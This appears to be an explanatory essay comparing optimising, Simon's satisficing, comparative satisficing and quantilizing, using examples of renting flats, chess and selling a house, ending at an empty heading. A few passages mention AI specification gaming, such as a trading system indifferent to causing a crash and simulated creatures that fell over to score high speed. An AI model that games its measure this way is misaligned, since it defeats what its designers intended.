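# Can satisficing and quantilizing avoid the costs of full optimisation?

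## What choosing the best costs, and three rules that stop short of it

Decision theory studies how a person, a firm or a machine ought to choose among options. Its standard answer is to optimise, or maximise, which means taking an option that is at least as good as every other. This leaves open how to find the best option, and the search can take more time and effort than it is worth. It also assumes that the chooser's method of ranking options is correct. If the method is flawed, the top-ranked option can be terrible.

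Several writers have proposed rules that deliberately stop short of the best. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon described satisficing, which means examining options in turn and taking the first that is good enough. Comparative satisficing, which measures "good enough" against the best option available, belongs to a discussion that the philosopher Michael Slote opened in the 1980s. Quantilizing, the newest of the three, means choosing at random from the top fraction of a range of actions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015).

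### Listing, evaluating, choosing

In 1984 the philosopher Philip Pettit split choice into three steps: list the options, evaluate them and choose one. A maximiser lists and evaluates all the options before choosing one. A satisficer doesn't have to finish one step before starting the next, and may find, evaluate and choose one option before looking for a second.

For example, a person might be looking for a flat in a city where 1,000 are to let. To optimise fully, they would list all 1,000, score each on how good it would be to rent (say from 0 to 100, taking price into account), and take the one with the highest score.

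Even listing the options is harder than it sounds, because the option set includes everything open to the chooser, noticed or not, which is nearly always more than the chooser looks at. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, points out that house buyers knock only on doors with a "for sale" sign, though an owner without a sign might sell too. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, uses separate symbols for the full set of alternatives and the smaller set that the chooser "considers". Someone who has viewed thirty flats and taken the best has optimised over those thirty, but can't tell from the viewings alone whether that flat is also the best of the 1,000.

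Evaluating the options is more demanding still. On Simon's account of the classical theory, the chooser must be able to specify exactly what each option might lead to, with no unanticipated consequences, and give every outcome a definite value, or at least a definite range of values. The chooser must also be able to rank all the outcomes consistently, with no two incomparable. Most versions of the theory also require the chooser to know which outcome will follow from each option, or how probable each outcome is. Before choosing, the chooser must also decide what counts as "best". A tenant who can't tell whether the upstairs neighbour plays the drums might compare flats by their worst case, or by the average over quiet and noisy neighbours, and the two methods can lead to different choices.

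Schmidtz illustrates the difference between satisficing and optimising with a diner who walks down a cafeteria line, looking for a meal that is nutritious and reasonably tasty. If she is satisficing, she takes the first meal that meets both tests, whereas if she is optimising, she keeps looking until the line ends or her time runs out, then takes the best meal she has seen. She may well end up with the same meal either way, but for Schmidtz the two strategies differ in their rule for when to stop looking.

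A chooser's aspiration level is the value at or above which an option counts as good enough. It need not be low. Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing, which is a way of pursuing what one wants, from moderation in how much one wants. A person whose idea of a satisfactory life is to be a millionaire by thirty can be a satisficer, and a person with modest wants can try to optimise every one of them.

### Two things that "cost" can mean

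Complaints about optimising tend to run two costs together.

Search cost is the time, money or computation needed to find, evaluate and compare options. Viewing 1,000 flats at half an hour each takes 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks, and by then other people will have rented most of the good ones. Other problems have far too many options to check them all. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A machine checking a billion of them every second would need about 30 million years.

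Even when there are few options, finding the best one can take more effort than it's worth if the choice matters little. In Schmidtz's example, the less a shopper cares about the difference between a satisfactory toothpaste and the best one, the more reason there is to stop at the satisfactory one.

Over-optimisation harm is the loss that arises when the option scoring highest on an imperfect measure is bad by the true standard. Suppose the flat-hunter scores flats only by their online listings, using the photographs, rent, distance to work and pet policy. Some of the listings will be fakes. Since 2020 people have reported nearly 65,000 rental scams to the US Federal Trade Commission, with losses of about $65 million, according to the FTC's *Rental scams hit home with $65 million in reported losses* (2025). The agency thinks most cases go unreported. Scammers often copy a genuine listing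 and change the contact details, or invent a flat with attractive pictures and a below-market rent. The FTC warns that whatever a renter's must-haves are, some fake listing will meet them all. So a tenant who sorts 1,000 listings by score and takes the top one is choosing from the part of the list where fakes are likely to be.

This problem can arise even when nobody cheats. A listing can rank first because the flat is excellent or because the listing flatters it, and the more listings there are, the more likely it is that one flatters its flat enormously. The score may be a fair guide to an ordinary flat in the middle of the list, but at the very top it is hard to tell high value from large error. Work on AI offers many such cases, because the designer must write the measure down and the machine optimises it as written. MIRI's example is a system that is tasked with winning money on the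 stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes simulated creatures that experimenters evolved to walk, using speed as the measure of success. The creatures grew large legs and fell over, which gave them a high velocity without any walking.

A chooser can incur either cost without the other. A tenant who sorts the listings by computer spends almost nothing on the search but may lose a deposit to a fake. A tenant who visits every flat with a surveyor and a lawyer is unlikely to fall for a fake but pays for a full search. A rule may therefore reduce the search without making the choice safer, or do the reverse.

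### The same 1,000 flats under each rule

Suppose the highest score among the 1,000 flats is 96, the tenth-highest is 90, and fifty flats score 80 or more. The maximiser takes the flat that scores 96.

A satisficer of Simon's kind sets an aspiration level, such as a score of 80, views flats in whatever order they come, and takes the first that reaches it. In this absolute-level satisficing, "good enough" means reaching a fixed level, whatever the alternatives are. The level could also be a price or a share of a wish list. Schmidtz reports that Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first house with at least 85% of them. The first one he looked at had exactly 85%, so he bought it. Although Rosenberg's standard was a percentage, it was absolute because he judged houses against his own list rather than against the best house on the market.

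Comparative satisficing counts an option as good enough if it comes reasonably close to the best available, for example if it has at least 90% of the best option's value. (Such a percentage makes sense only if the scale has a true zero, so that a flat scoring 80 is twice as good as one scoring 40.) This rule can be stricter or more lenient than the first tenant's fixed threshold of 80. If the best flat scores 96, the comparative threshold is 86.4, so a flat scoring 82 fails, although the first tenant would accept it. In a worse city, where the best flat scores 60, the threshold drops to 54. A comparative satisficer can still accept a flat there, while the first tenant would reject them all.

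A quantilizer draws an action at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, ranked by estimated value. If the base distribution makes all 1,000 flats equally likely and *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top ten flats, which score between 90 and 96, and each has a one-in-ten chance. Carey explains that at *q* = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, here a random draw with equal chances for every flat, and that as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions the base distribution includes.

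The base distribution matters as much as *q*, though the flat example obscures this by giving every flat an equal chance. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on applying the rule to generative AI models, describes the base distribution as a set of outputs that people think "normal" or unlikely to lead to disaster. MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. For flats, that could mean weighting each one by how likely an ordinary tenant in the city is to rent it. The top 1% is then 1% of the probability, which may not be ten flats. If the three highest-scoring flats together account for 1% of what ordinary tenants choose, the quantilizer picks from those three. A flat that no ordinary tenant would take has no weight, so the quantilizer never picks it, however well it scores.

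Quantilizing, if done literally, saves no search, because the tenant has to score every flat to know which ten are on top. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* criticises quantilizing for requiring a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. Quantilizing is mainly meant to address the harm from over-optimisation, whereas Simon's satisficing is mainly meant to reduce the effort of searching.

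Slote also defends sub-maximisation, which is choosing an option while knowing that a better one is available, and which none of these rules quite amounts to. Suppose the tenant has finished searching, can take either the flat at 85 or the flat at 96, and has no doubt about the scores. Slote thinks that it can be rational to take the flat at 85, because it can be enough. He uses "satisficing" for this as well as for ending a search early. Schmidtz, who keeps the word for a rule about when to stop looking, finds it hard to see the point of a suboptimal choice once the options are clearly ranked. Simon's satisficer, by contrast, stops before he knows whether anything better exists. The quantilizing tenant knows that a higher-scoring flat exists but not that it is better, and draws at random only because the scores may be wrong.

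### Where the views part

Everyone in this debate accepts that searching has costs. Schmidtz notes that a sophisticated optimiser also stops when further search is not worthwhile, and some defenders of optimisation conclude that satisficing is just optimisation with search costs included. The disagreements are about four more specific questions, and a rule that does well on one can do badly on another.

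The rules differ first in what the chooser must know to certify a choice, meaning to be entitled to claim that it meets the rule's standard. A satisficer with a fixed level of 80 can certify a flat that scores 83 from that score alone. Certifying the flat at 96 as the best takes some assurance about the other 999. The comparative satisficer seems to need the same assurance, since he can't know what 90% of the best is until he knows the best, and the quantilizing tenant has to establish that a flat is in the top ten.

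A good-enough option may be hard to find even if it is easy to recognise. If fifty flats out of 1,000 reach the level and they come up in random order, the satisficer needs about twenty viewings on average to find one. If only one flat reaches it, the average is about 500. If none does, the satisficer views all 1,000 without finding a satisfactory flat. Simon grants that his procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory alternative exists.

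Stopping early also has a downside, and the views differ on how large it is and whether it matters. The tenant with the fixed level of 80 may end up with a flat scoring as much as 16 points below the best one. The comparative satisficer loses at most 9.6 points, and the quantilizing tenant at most 6. But if the measure is faulty, a flat with a lower score may be no worse.

The rules also differ in how likely they are to cause harm. Suppose the listing that scores 96 is a fake. A maximiser who relies on the listings sends the deposit. A quantilizing tenant does so one time in ten. A satisficer does so only if the fake comes up before the forty-nine other listings that score at least 80. In a random order that happens one time in fifty, but a scammer who pays to have the listing shown first can make it certain. Under comparative satisficing, a fake with the top score also raises the threshold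 for every other listing. If it scored 100 and the best genuine flat scored 89, only the fake would be within 90% of the best score. The acceptable chance of a bad draw depends on how much harm it would do. A tenant can survive losing a deposit, but a one-in-ten chance of something irreversible may be far too high.

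## Simon's case: stop at the first satisfactory option

Simon's rule starts from the fact that people often can't do the calculations optimising requires. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) dates his interest in the problem to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and kept disagreeing about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money between the two until the last dollar did equal good in either use. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. The two managers also saw playgrounds differently, one as a patch of green in a crowded city and the other as a place for children to play with adults on hand.

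In his 1955 paper, Simon raised the same difficulty for the classical theory in general, which assumes definite values, complete rankings and known probabilities. He saw no evidence that people do, or could do, the computations this requires when choices are at all complex, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind. He described procedures that people seem to use instead, drawing on common experience rather than systematic experiments, and thought they might also serve as advice.

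### Satisfactory or unsatisfactory

Simon's first simplification is to grade outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might set an aspiration level of $15,000 and treat any price at or above it as satisfactory. The pay-off, *V*, is then 1 for those prices and 0 for any lower price.

Simon himself raises the obvious objection that any rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are very satisfactory prices. He replies that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. He also replies that extra money may matter less and less. If the seller needs about $15,000 to buy the next house, falling short is a disaster while going over is merely pleasant, so a scale with two values is a fair approximation to what the seller wants.

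These replies support different claims about the two-valued scale. The scale comes close to describing the seller's preferences if extra money soon stops mattering to him. But when offers come one at a time, he may want $25,000 as much as ever, and the scale describes only how he decides about the current offer.

### Find the outcomes first, then the option

With a two-valued pay-off, a choice takes two steps. Let *S* be the set of all possible outcomes and *S*ₐ the set of outcomes that might follow from option *a*. The chooser first looks for a subset *S*′ of *S* that contains only satisfactory outcomes, so *V*(*s*) = 1 for every *s* in *S*′, and then looks for an option *a* whose possible outcomes all lie in that subset, so *S*ₐ ⊆ *S*′.

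Suppose a tenant will be satisfied with any flat that is quiet, costs less than $1,500 a month and is within half an hour of work. She finds one that meets the limits on rent and travel, but she doesn't know whether the upstairs neighbour plays the drums. As far as she knows, taking the flat could lead to a quiet home or a noisy one. The noisy one is not in *S*′, so the flat doesn't qualify yet. She can ask the neighbour. If the answer is no, only the quiet outcome remains, and she can take the flat.

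The example also shows how the rule saves information. At the start, a chooser may know so little that any option could lead to any outcome. Simon's chooser doesn't try to clear up all of this. She settles what would satisfy her, and then gathers only the information that bears on whether an option will deliver it. The tenant has to find out whether the flat is quiet enough, but not how much quieter it is than the one across the road. (Simon compares this to linear programming, a mathematical planning method, in which checking that a plan stays within given limits is a different job from finding the best plan.)

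The rule needs no probabilities, and any option that qualifies is certain to have a satisfactory outcome. But almost any flat could burn down, so a tenant who applied the rule literally would have to reject nearly all of them. Simon's 1953 draft of the paper included two looser versions, neither of which is in the published paper. One accepts an option if its expected value (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) reaches a set level. The other accepts an option if the chance of falling below the level is small enough. Both would let the tenant accept a flat despite the risk of fire, but both require probabilities.

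### The chess trial

Simon thought that chess players choose moves in much this way in the middle and end game. White has in mind some positions, perhaps ten moves ahead, that are clearly won. White picks a move that would lead to one of them if Black replied in a certain way, and then works through Black's other replies. Some lead to positions that White hadn't thought of but now recognises as won, and White adds these to the set of won positions. If Black has a reply that escapes, White drops the move and tries another. White only has to notice when a position has changed from won to drawn, or from drawn to lost, and doesn't need to score positions on a fine scale.

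He tried the procedure on two middle-game positions to see how much work it might save. In each, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play out of the 10²⁴ or so legal variations of a sixteen-move sequence.

This was a rough trial, which Simon reported in a footnote, and it covered only two positions, which may have been favourable. In his draft, he calls them "combinations", the chess term for a planned series of forcing moves, which leave the opponent few sensible replies. The saving might be much smaller in a quiet position, where each side has a dozen reasonable moves. So the trial shows that the saving can be enormous, but it doesn't give a typical figure.

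Simon also said that this reduction in search depends on what share of the won positions a player can recognise as won. Every chess position is won, lost or drawn, but a player can't always tell which. If the recognisable wins make up a significant share, the search may be manageable, but if they are rare, White has to look much further ahead to reach one.

The draft adds that an attacker may be wrong about which positions are clearly won, and that the defender's best hope is to find the lines the attacker has misjudged. Likewise, any satisficer's guarantee of a satisfactory outcome is only as reliable as its judgement of what is satisfactory and where each option can lead.

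### Several goals at once

Classical theory requires a single scale on which to compare everything. Someone choosing between two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and have no common unit for them. Simon lets the chooser set a separate aspiration level for each goal. An outcome *s* is satisfactory when its value on every goal *i* reaches the level for that goal, or *V*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *k*ᵢ.

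Simon applies the same idea to groups, with each member setting their own satisfactory level. The Milwaukee managers could have looked for a budget that kept the grass green enough for one and paid for enough supervisors for the other, without agreeing on how much grass upkeep to give up for an extra supervisor.

But a rule of this kind allows no trade-offs. A job that pays three times the salary level but is in a slightly too cold city fails, while a job that barely reaches all four levels passes. Four decades later, in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) still required an option to meet the chooser's aspirations on every dimension. He observed that people generally want a large gain on one dimension to make up for a small loss on another. That makes the rule more realistic than it looks, but it is still too strict, since people will accept the loss if the gain is large enough.

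### How many options a satisficer examines

Simple arithmetic gives a more general idea of the saving than the chess trial does. Suppose that a share *p* of the options is satisfactory, that the chooser can recognise them, and that options come up in random order from a very large set. Let *E* be the expected number of options examined. The chooser always examines the first option. With probability 1 − *p* it isn't satisfactory, and the chooser can then expect to examine *E* more. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

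The size of the option set doesn't appear in the formula. If *p* = 0.05, the satisficer examines twenty options on average, whether the city has 1,000 flats or a million. Someone who has to check every flat to find the best would need 1,000 viewings in the first case and a million in the second. Slightly more than half of the satisficer's searches end within fourteen viewings, but about one in ten continues past forty-five.

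In a small set, the average number of options examined is a little lower than 1/*p*, because each rejected option leaves fewer unsatisfactory ones. With *N* options of which *K* are satisfactory, the average is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). For the fifty flats out of 1,000 that score at least 80, this gives 19.6 rather than 20. Raising the aspiration level to 90 leaves only ten satisfactory flats, and the average rises to 91.

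Stopping at the first satisfactory option can still mean a very long search if such options are very rare. If *p* = 0.00001, the satisficer examines 100,000 options on average. At half an hour per viewing, that is 50,000 hours, or about twenty-five years of full-time work. *p* can be this low even without extreme standards. Five requirements are enough if they are independent and one flat in ten meets each, since 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. In a city with 1,000 flats to let, there would be a 99% chance that none met all five.

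Assuming random order is often too pessimistic, because choosers usually have some idea of where to look. Simon's chess player begins with a move that seems to lead to a win, rather than trying legal moves at random. A chooser with good hunches will need fewer than 1/*p* tries on average, but one who has bad hunches or is steered by a salesman may need more.

### Order and aspiration

A satisficer's choice can depend on the order in which options appear. Two people who score flats in the same way and accept the first one that reaches 80 may choose differently, because one happens to see a flat at 81 first and the other a flat at 95. If they both viewed every flat and took the best, they would choose the same one, barring ties, whatever the viewing order. Similarly, a chess player who finds a move that forces mate generally plays it without checking whether another move does too. To predict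 which mating move the player will choose, an observer would have to know the order in which the player considers moves, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of that. In a house sale, the buyers set the order by making their offers one after another.

The aspiration level can also change. It rises when the chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this a vague principle, though he thought it had a good basis in psychology. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, illustrate it with a house seller. Several offers just below her minimum price may encourage her to raise it, and a run of low bids may lead her to reduce it.

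This adjustment helps if no option is good enough. Suppose a tenant starts by insisting on a score of 97 in a city where the best flat scores 96, and lowers his level by a point after every five rejections. Unless he finds a flat sooner, his level will be down to 80 after eighty-five viewings, and one flat in twenty passes at that level. A flat he turned down earlier may also pass, if it is still free. In a worse city, where nothing scores above 60, his level would keep falling until some flat met it. He would then be adapting to what the city offers, as a comparative satisficer does, but without needing to know the best flat's score.

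When many options are satisfactory, raising the aspiration level reduces their number. Simon thought that raising and lowering the level as needed would tend to leave the chooser with at least one satisfactory option, but not many more.

A chooser who can't find a satisfactory option can either lower their standards or look for options outside the set considered so far. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't work out. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he allowed, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event. Simon calls this crude empiricism, and it is only an anecdote, but most people will recognise the behaviour. On his account, the more persistent choosers are, the more they widen the search rather than lower their standards.

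The 1955 paper leaves open how quickly the level should move, and Giarlotta and Petralia note that there is still no generally accepted theory of how such levels change. The speed of adjustment largely determines how long the search lasts. If the tenant had lowered his level after every fifty rejections instead of every five, he might have viewed 850 flats before it reached 80.

### No estimate of what more information would cost

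An optimiser who has viewed thirty flats has to estimate whether the chance of finding a better one justifies the effort of viewing another. Simon claims, in another footnote, that his procedure makes such an estimate unnecessary. When the pay-off has only two values, an option that is certain to be satisfactory already has the higher one, so more information can't improve on it, however easy that information is to get.

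That argument is sound for a chooser who really has only two grades of outcome. It is weaker for the seller who would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, since waiting another week might be well worth it to him. It also applies only once the chooser has found a satisfactory option. Before then, the chooser has to decide how long to hold out, and Simon's answer is an aspiration level that falls during the search. He suggests that the cost of getting better information might be one measure of how hard the search is, and so of how far the level should drop. Costs therefore still affect the choice, but the chooser can respond to them as they arise without forecasting them. For example, a tenant worn out by forty viewings can lower her standards without working out what another forty would bring.

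Simon preferred this rule to calculating when to stop because choosers generally know neither the costs of search nor how to weigh their goals against one another. If pay-offs and search costs were both measurable on one scale, he says, it would make sense to speak of an optimal degree of persistence. He added in the Nobel lecture that estimating the costs and returns of further search gives the chooser another hard problem when the decision was already too complex. He conceded that in the long run, adapting aspiration levels might lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs included. He valued his procedure because a person could follow it with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information.

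An appendix to Simon's 1955 paper shows that a house seller who knew the probability of every future offer could compute the best price to hold out for. Simon's ordinary seller neither knows nor calculates these probabilities. He starts with a high price, sees what people offer, and raises or lowers the price until an offer meets it.

### Giving up the search for the best

Simon did not oppose optimising where it was feasible. He helped to develop a method for companies that face fluctuating demand and have to balance the cost of holding stock against the cost of changing production and employment. The full problem was often too hard to compute. If all the costs are quadratic, meaning that they depend on the variables and their squares, the best decision rule is a linear formula, and the company needs to know only its expected sales, not the probability of each possible level of sales. The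 formula is optimal for the simplified company but at best satisfactory for the real one. Simon counted this as one way to satisfice. Another was to look for a satisfactory solution to a more realistic problem, and he thought that neither was better in general. *Satisficing* (2022), a later review, argues that satisficing can fall short where the probabilities are known, and can beat more complex methods where nobody can determine the best action.

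Simon doesn't suggest that a person should turn down a better option that is available. He writes that the satisficer accepts what is good enough "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". If the seller in the 1955 paper receives several offers above his acceptance price on the same day, he takes the highest. He gives up only the higher offers that might have come later, and he doesn't know whether there would have been any.

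## The optimiser's reply: count the cost of search and optimise that

An optimiser would say that the house seller who takes a satisfactory offer may well be choosing his best option, even though he might have got more by waiting. Waiting is one of his options too, but it takes time and may bring nothing. By the same reasoning, a tenant who insists on viewing all 1,000 flats isn't optimising more thoroughly than one who stops at the twentieth, because she has ignored the time the extra viewings take.

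Economists have been working out search costs for decades. In 1961 George Stigler asked how many shops a buyer should visit when prices for the same thing vary. Each extra quote lowers the best price the buyer can expect, but usually by less than the quote before it, so the buyer should stop when the expected saving no longer covers the cost of another visit. Stigler's buyer settles the number of visits in advance, whereas the job-seeker in John McCall's 1970 paper gets wage offers one at a time and decides after each whether to keep looking. The philosophers Jan Narveson and Michael Byron have both used this kind of reasoning to argue against the idea that satisficing is a rival to optimising. On this view, stopping at a good-enough option makes sense because it helps people with limited time do as well as they can overall.

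### When another look is worth its cost

Dean (2017) works out the best stopping rule for a car buyer in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing*. The buyer learns exactly how good a car is when she looks at it, and not before. Each look costs her *c*. A probability density *f*(*u*) over values *u* represents her beliefs about what she is likely to find. She can go back to any car she has already seen.

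Suppose she has looked at every car but one. If the last car is worse than the best she has seen, she keeps the best one and has wasted *c*. If it is better, she gains the difference between the two. She should look whenever this gain, averaged over everything the last car might turn out to be, is at least *c*. The better her best car so far, the less she can expect to gain, so there is one value at which the expected gain and the cost balance. This is the reservation value, *u*\*, and it solves

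*c* = ∫ (*u* − *u*\*) *f*(*u*) d*u*,

where the integral runs over all values above *u*\*. What she has already spent on looking doesn't appear in the equation, because she can't get it back either way.

Now suppose two cars are left. If her best so far is below *u*\*, she should look at another, because one more look is worth taking even if she has to stop straight afterwards. If her best is above *u*\*, it will still be above *u*\* after the next look, so that look would be her last, and a last look isn't worth taking above *u*\*. The same argument works with three cars left, or 300. So however many cars are left, she should stop at the first one worth more than *u*\*, and if none is, take the best on the lot.

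Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each look costs 0.005, and the options never run out. (On a 100-point scale for flats, a viewing would cost half a point.) The integral is then (1 − *u*\*)²/2. Setting it equal to 0.005 gives 1 − *u*\* = 0.1, so *u*\* = 0.9. One option in ten passes, so the search takes ten looks on average, at an average total cost of 0.05. The options that pass are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, so they average 0.95, and subtracting the search cost leaves a net value of 0.90. This equals the reservation value because someone holding an option worth exactly *u*\* is indifferent between keeping it and searching on.

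Other levels do worse:

| Stopping rule | Average number of looks | Average value chosen | Average search cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first option | 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| Stop at 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.83 |
| Stop at 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.925 | 0.033 | 0.89 |
| Stop at 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Stop at 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| Stop at 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
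| Examine 100, take the best | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Examining 100 options and taking the best is slightly worse than taking the first one. A buyer who fixes the number of looks in advance, as Stigler's does, should choose thirteen, which nets about 0.86. She falls short of 0.90 because she keeps looking even after finding a good option early, and has to stop after thirteen even if all of them were poor.

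In the table, any level between 0.85 and 0.95 nets at least 0.875, so people who can't calculate the best level lose little by making a rough guess. But aiming too high is riskier than aiming too low. A level 0.2 below the best one loses about 0.07, while a level only 0.08 above it loses 0.16, because options that good are rare and take many looks to find.

Deriving the level, rather than picking one, shows how it should change, and Dean lists the effects. The level falls as the cost of looking rises. In the example, quadrupling the cost to 0.02 lowers the level from 0.9 to 0.8 and halves the average search to five looks. The level rises when options vary more around the same average, because a searcher can reject the bad ones and keep the good. If values ran only from 0.4 to 0.6, at the original cost, the level would be about 0.56 and the average search would take four or five looks. If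 every option improves by the same amount, the level rises by that amount too. The level does not depend on the number of options, although people in Dean's experiments held out for more when there were more options.

### The same rule with a different source

This rule has the same form as Simon's, which is the best evidence for the optimiser's reply. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to set the level at which an option is good enough. Simon's chooser adjusts it as she searches, whereas the optimiser calculates it from the cost of search and the spread of the options' values.

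The match depends on specific assumptions, as Dean points out. One is that the searcher learns nothing about *f* along the way. Suppose a tenant arrives in a city and doesn't know which of two kinds it is. In one, every flat scores 40. In the other, half the flats score 60 and half score 95. Each viewing takes half a point off her final score. If the first flat scores 40, she should take it, since all the others are the same. If it scores 60, she should keep looking, because she will need two more viewings on average to find a 95, which gains her 35 points and loses her one. So she should accept a 40 and refuse a 60, which no single aspiration level would allow. When searchers learn as they go, the best rule may no longer look like satisficing.

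Schmidtz points out that optimising and satisficing need different information even when they stop at the same option. His optimiser multiplies the chance of finding a better option by what finding it would be worth, and stops when the result is less than the cost of searching further. Suppose a tenant has found a flat that scores 85, thinks that one flat in twenty is better, and expects a better one to score six points more. Another viewing is worth 0.3 of a point to her on average, so if it would cost half a point, she should stop. A satisficer who accepts any flat scoring at least 80 would also stop there, without estimating the chance of finding a better flat, how much better it would be, or the cost of another viewing.

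An optimiser could answer that the figures explain why stopping was right, even if nobody worked them out. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim from a description of how satisficers choose to an account of why satisficing is a good policy when it is one. Schmidtz objects to descriptions that credit people with calculations they don't perform and often lack the information to perform.

Schmidtz largely sides with the optimiser on that question. He distinguishes local optimising, which aims to make one part of life, such as housing or a career, go as well as possible, from global optimising, which aims to do the same for life as a whole. A global optimiser will satisfice a great deal, because a month spent finding a slightly better flat is a month away from her children and her work. Schmidtz thinks satisficing can be valuable only as a means to something else, because it gives up the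 chance of a better result and the chooser needs a reason to do that.

Schmidtz also borrows a case from the philosopher John Pollock in which no option is best. An immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that he would always do better to wait another day. No day is the best day to drink it, and waiting for ever is the worst option. He can sensibly decide to drink it by the end of the year, but he can't defend New Year's Eve as the optimal date. Schmidtz says that picking some day was still the best thing to do, when the only alternative was never to drink the wine. Picking a day therefore counts as optimising at the wider level, but only after the immortal has settled the date by some other means.

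### What the house seller would have to know

The strongest support for the optimiser in Simon's 1955 paper is the appendix on selling a house. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price. If the highest offer that day is above it, he sells. Otherwise he keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon shows that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting and setting his prices optimally from then on, because he shouldn't accept less than waiting is worth, or refuse more.

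The seller finds his acceptance prices by working backwards from the last week. Suppose he has four weeks, must sell by the end of the fourth, and thinks that the best offer in each week is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. In the fourth week he takes whatever he is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so in the third week he should accept anything above $15,000. Half the time he gets such an offer, averaging $17,500, and half the time he goes on to the last week and expects $15,000. At the start of the third week he therefore expects the average of the two, $16,250, which is his acceptance price for the second week. Repeating the calculation gives about $16,950 for the first week.

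The price falls from week to week because the seller has fewer chances left. An aspiration level also falls during a disappointing search, but it falls in response to low offers. A run of low bids doesn't change this seller's prices, which he could have written down before the first offer arrived.

The deadline matters because in this example the seller otherwise loses nothing by waiting. If the same kinds of offer kept coming forever, he would always do better to hold out for a price even closer to $20,000, and like the immortal with his wine he would have no best price to set. Simon notes that the calculation works if the seller expects prices to fall fast enough, or puts a low enough value on money that arrives late. A final date on which the house is sure to sell also solves the problem.

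Once the seller has an acceptance price, he only has to compare it with the day's best offer. But to set that price, Simon says, he needs "virtually complete information" about the probability of offers in every later period that matters. A seller without this information has to approximate. He might assume, for example, that he could definitely get a particular price by a certain date, so that he doesn't have to think about anything after that date.

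An optimiser can do much worse if her probabilities are slightly wrong. In the earlier search, where each look costs 0.005, a searcher who believes values run up to 1 will hold out for 0.9. If values really stop at 0.92, only one option in forty-six is that good, so on average she spends 0.23 on looking and nets 0.68. With the right distribution, she would have held out for about 0.82 and netted 0.82. If values really stopped at 0.89, she would never find an acceptable option. A sensible optimiser would eventually notice that something was wrong. But to decide optimally when to draw that conclusion, she would need probabilities for all the distributions she might be facing, like the tenant who doesn't know which kind of city she is in, and that problem is harder than the original search.

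Simon thought the optimal price had some use. He thought that comparing the rationality of two procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both. But he says that how to behave sensibly with limited knowledge is a different question from how to get more knowledge and so behave better.

### Deciding how much to decide

Even when all the information is within reach, the optimiser has to ask whether it's worth collecting. Suppose a tenant who guessed would hold out for a value of 0.8, which nets 0.875 in the example above. If she researched the market, she would find that the right level is 0.9, which nets 0.90. The research would gain her 0.025, the same amount that five viewings would subtract. If it would take longer than five viewings, she should guess. But she can only make this comparison if she already has a fair idea of what the research would find, and getting that idea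 takes effort too.

The regress problem is that deciding how much to deliberate is itself a decision with costs, which seems to call for a further decision, and so on. Pettit wrote in 1984 that a maximiser can count the costs of maximising at one level only by moving up to the next. Schmidtz makes the same point with a shopper choosing toothpaste. The shopper could look for the exact moment when trying another brand stops being worth the trouble, but that takes more searching, and might take information that isn't worth gathering for toothpaste. Schmidtz agrees with the reply that the shopper needs to find the moment only roughly, and adds that looking for a stopping point close enough to the best one is satisficing.

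Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, builds the regress from a decision about how much to save for retirement. At the bottom level, the options are amounts of money. One level up, they are ways of deciding on an amount, such as following a rule of thumb or building a spreadsheet. Above that are ways of choosing between the rule of thumb and the spreadsheet, and the levels have no obvious end. Each level seems to improve on the one below because it includes a cost that the lower level left out. But it is then unclear which of these problems the saver really faces, or whether together they have a rational answer. The higher levels also take more effort to think through and soon offer less benefit.

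Ortega and Braun (2012) point out in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* that, oddly, a chooser with limited resources who tried to optimise within those limits would have to solve a harder problem than a chooser with no limits. She would have to compare all the same options and also handle a constraint.

Satisficers aren't obviously exempt. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that the way out is to decide at some level to stop deliberating and act, and that satisficing is how to do it. Thorstad replies that this needs an argument, since someone who acts without further thought may not act satisfactorily. A satisficer also has to choose an aspiration level, an order in which to look, and a way of changing the level when the evidence changes. People often deliberate about these choices, and could wonder how long to spend doing so.

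That seems right about satisficing as a theory of rational choice, but satisficers do have a practical advantage. The optimiser claims that the right place to stop is where costs and benefits balance, so any cost she hasn't examined is a gap in her account. A satisficer who takes her level from habit, or from the last flat she lived in, doesn't claim that the level is the best one, though she may still have chosen a bad one.

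### Ways out of the regress

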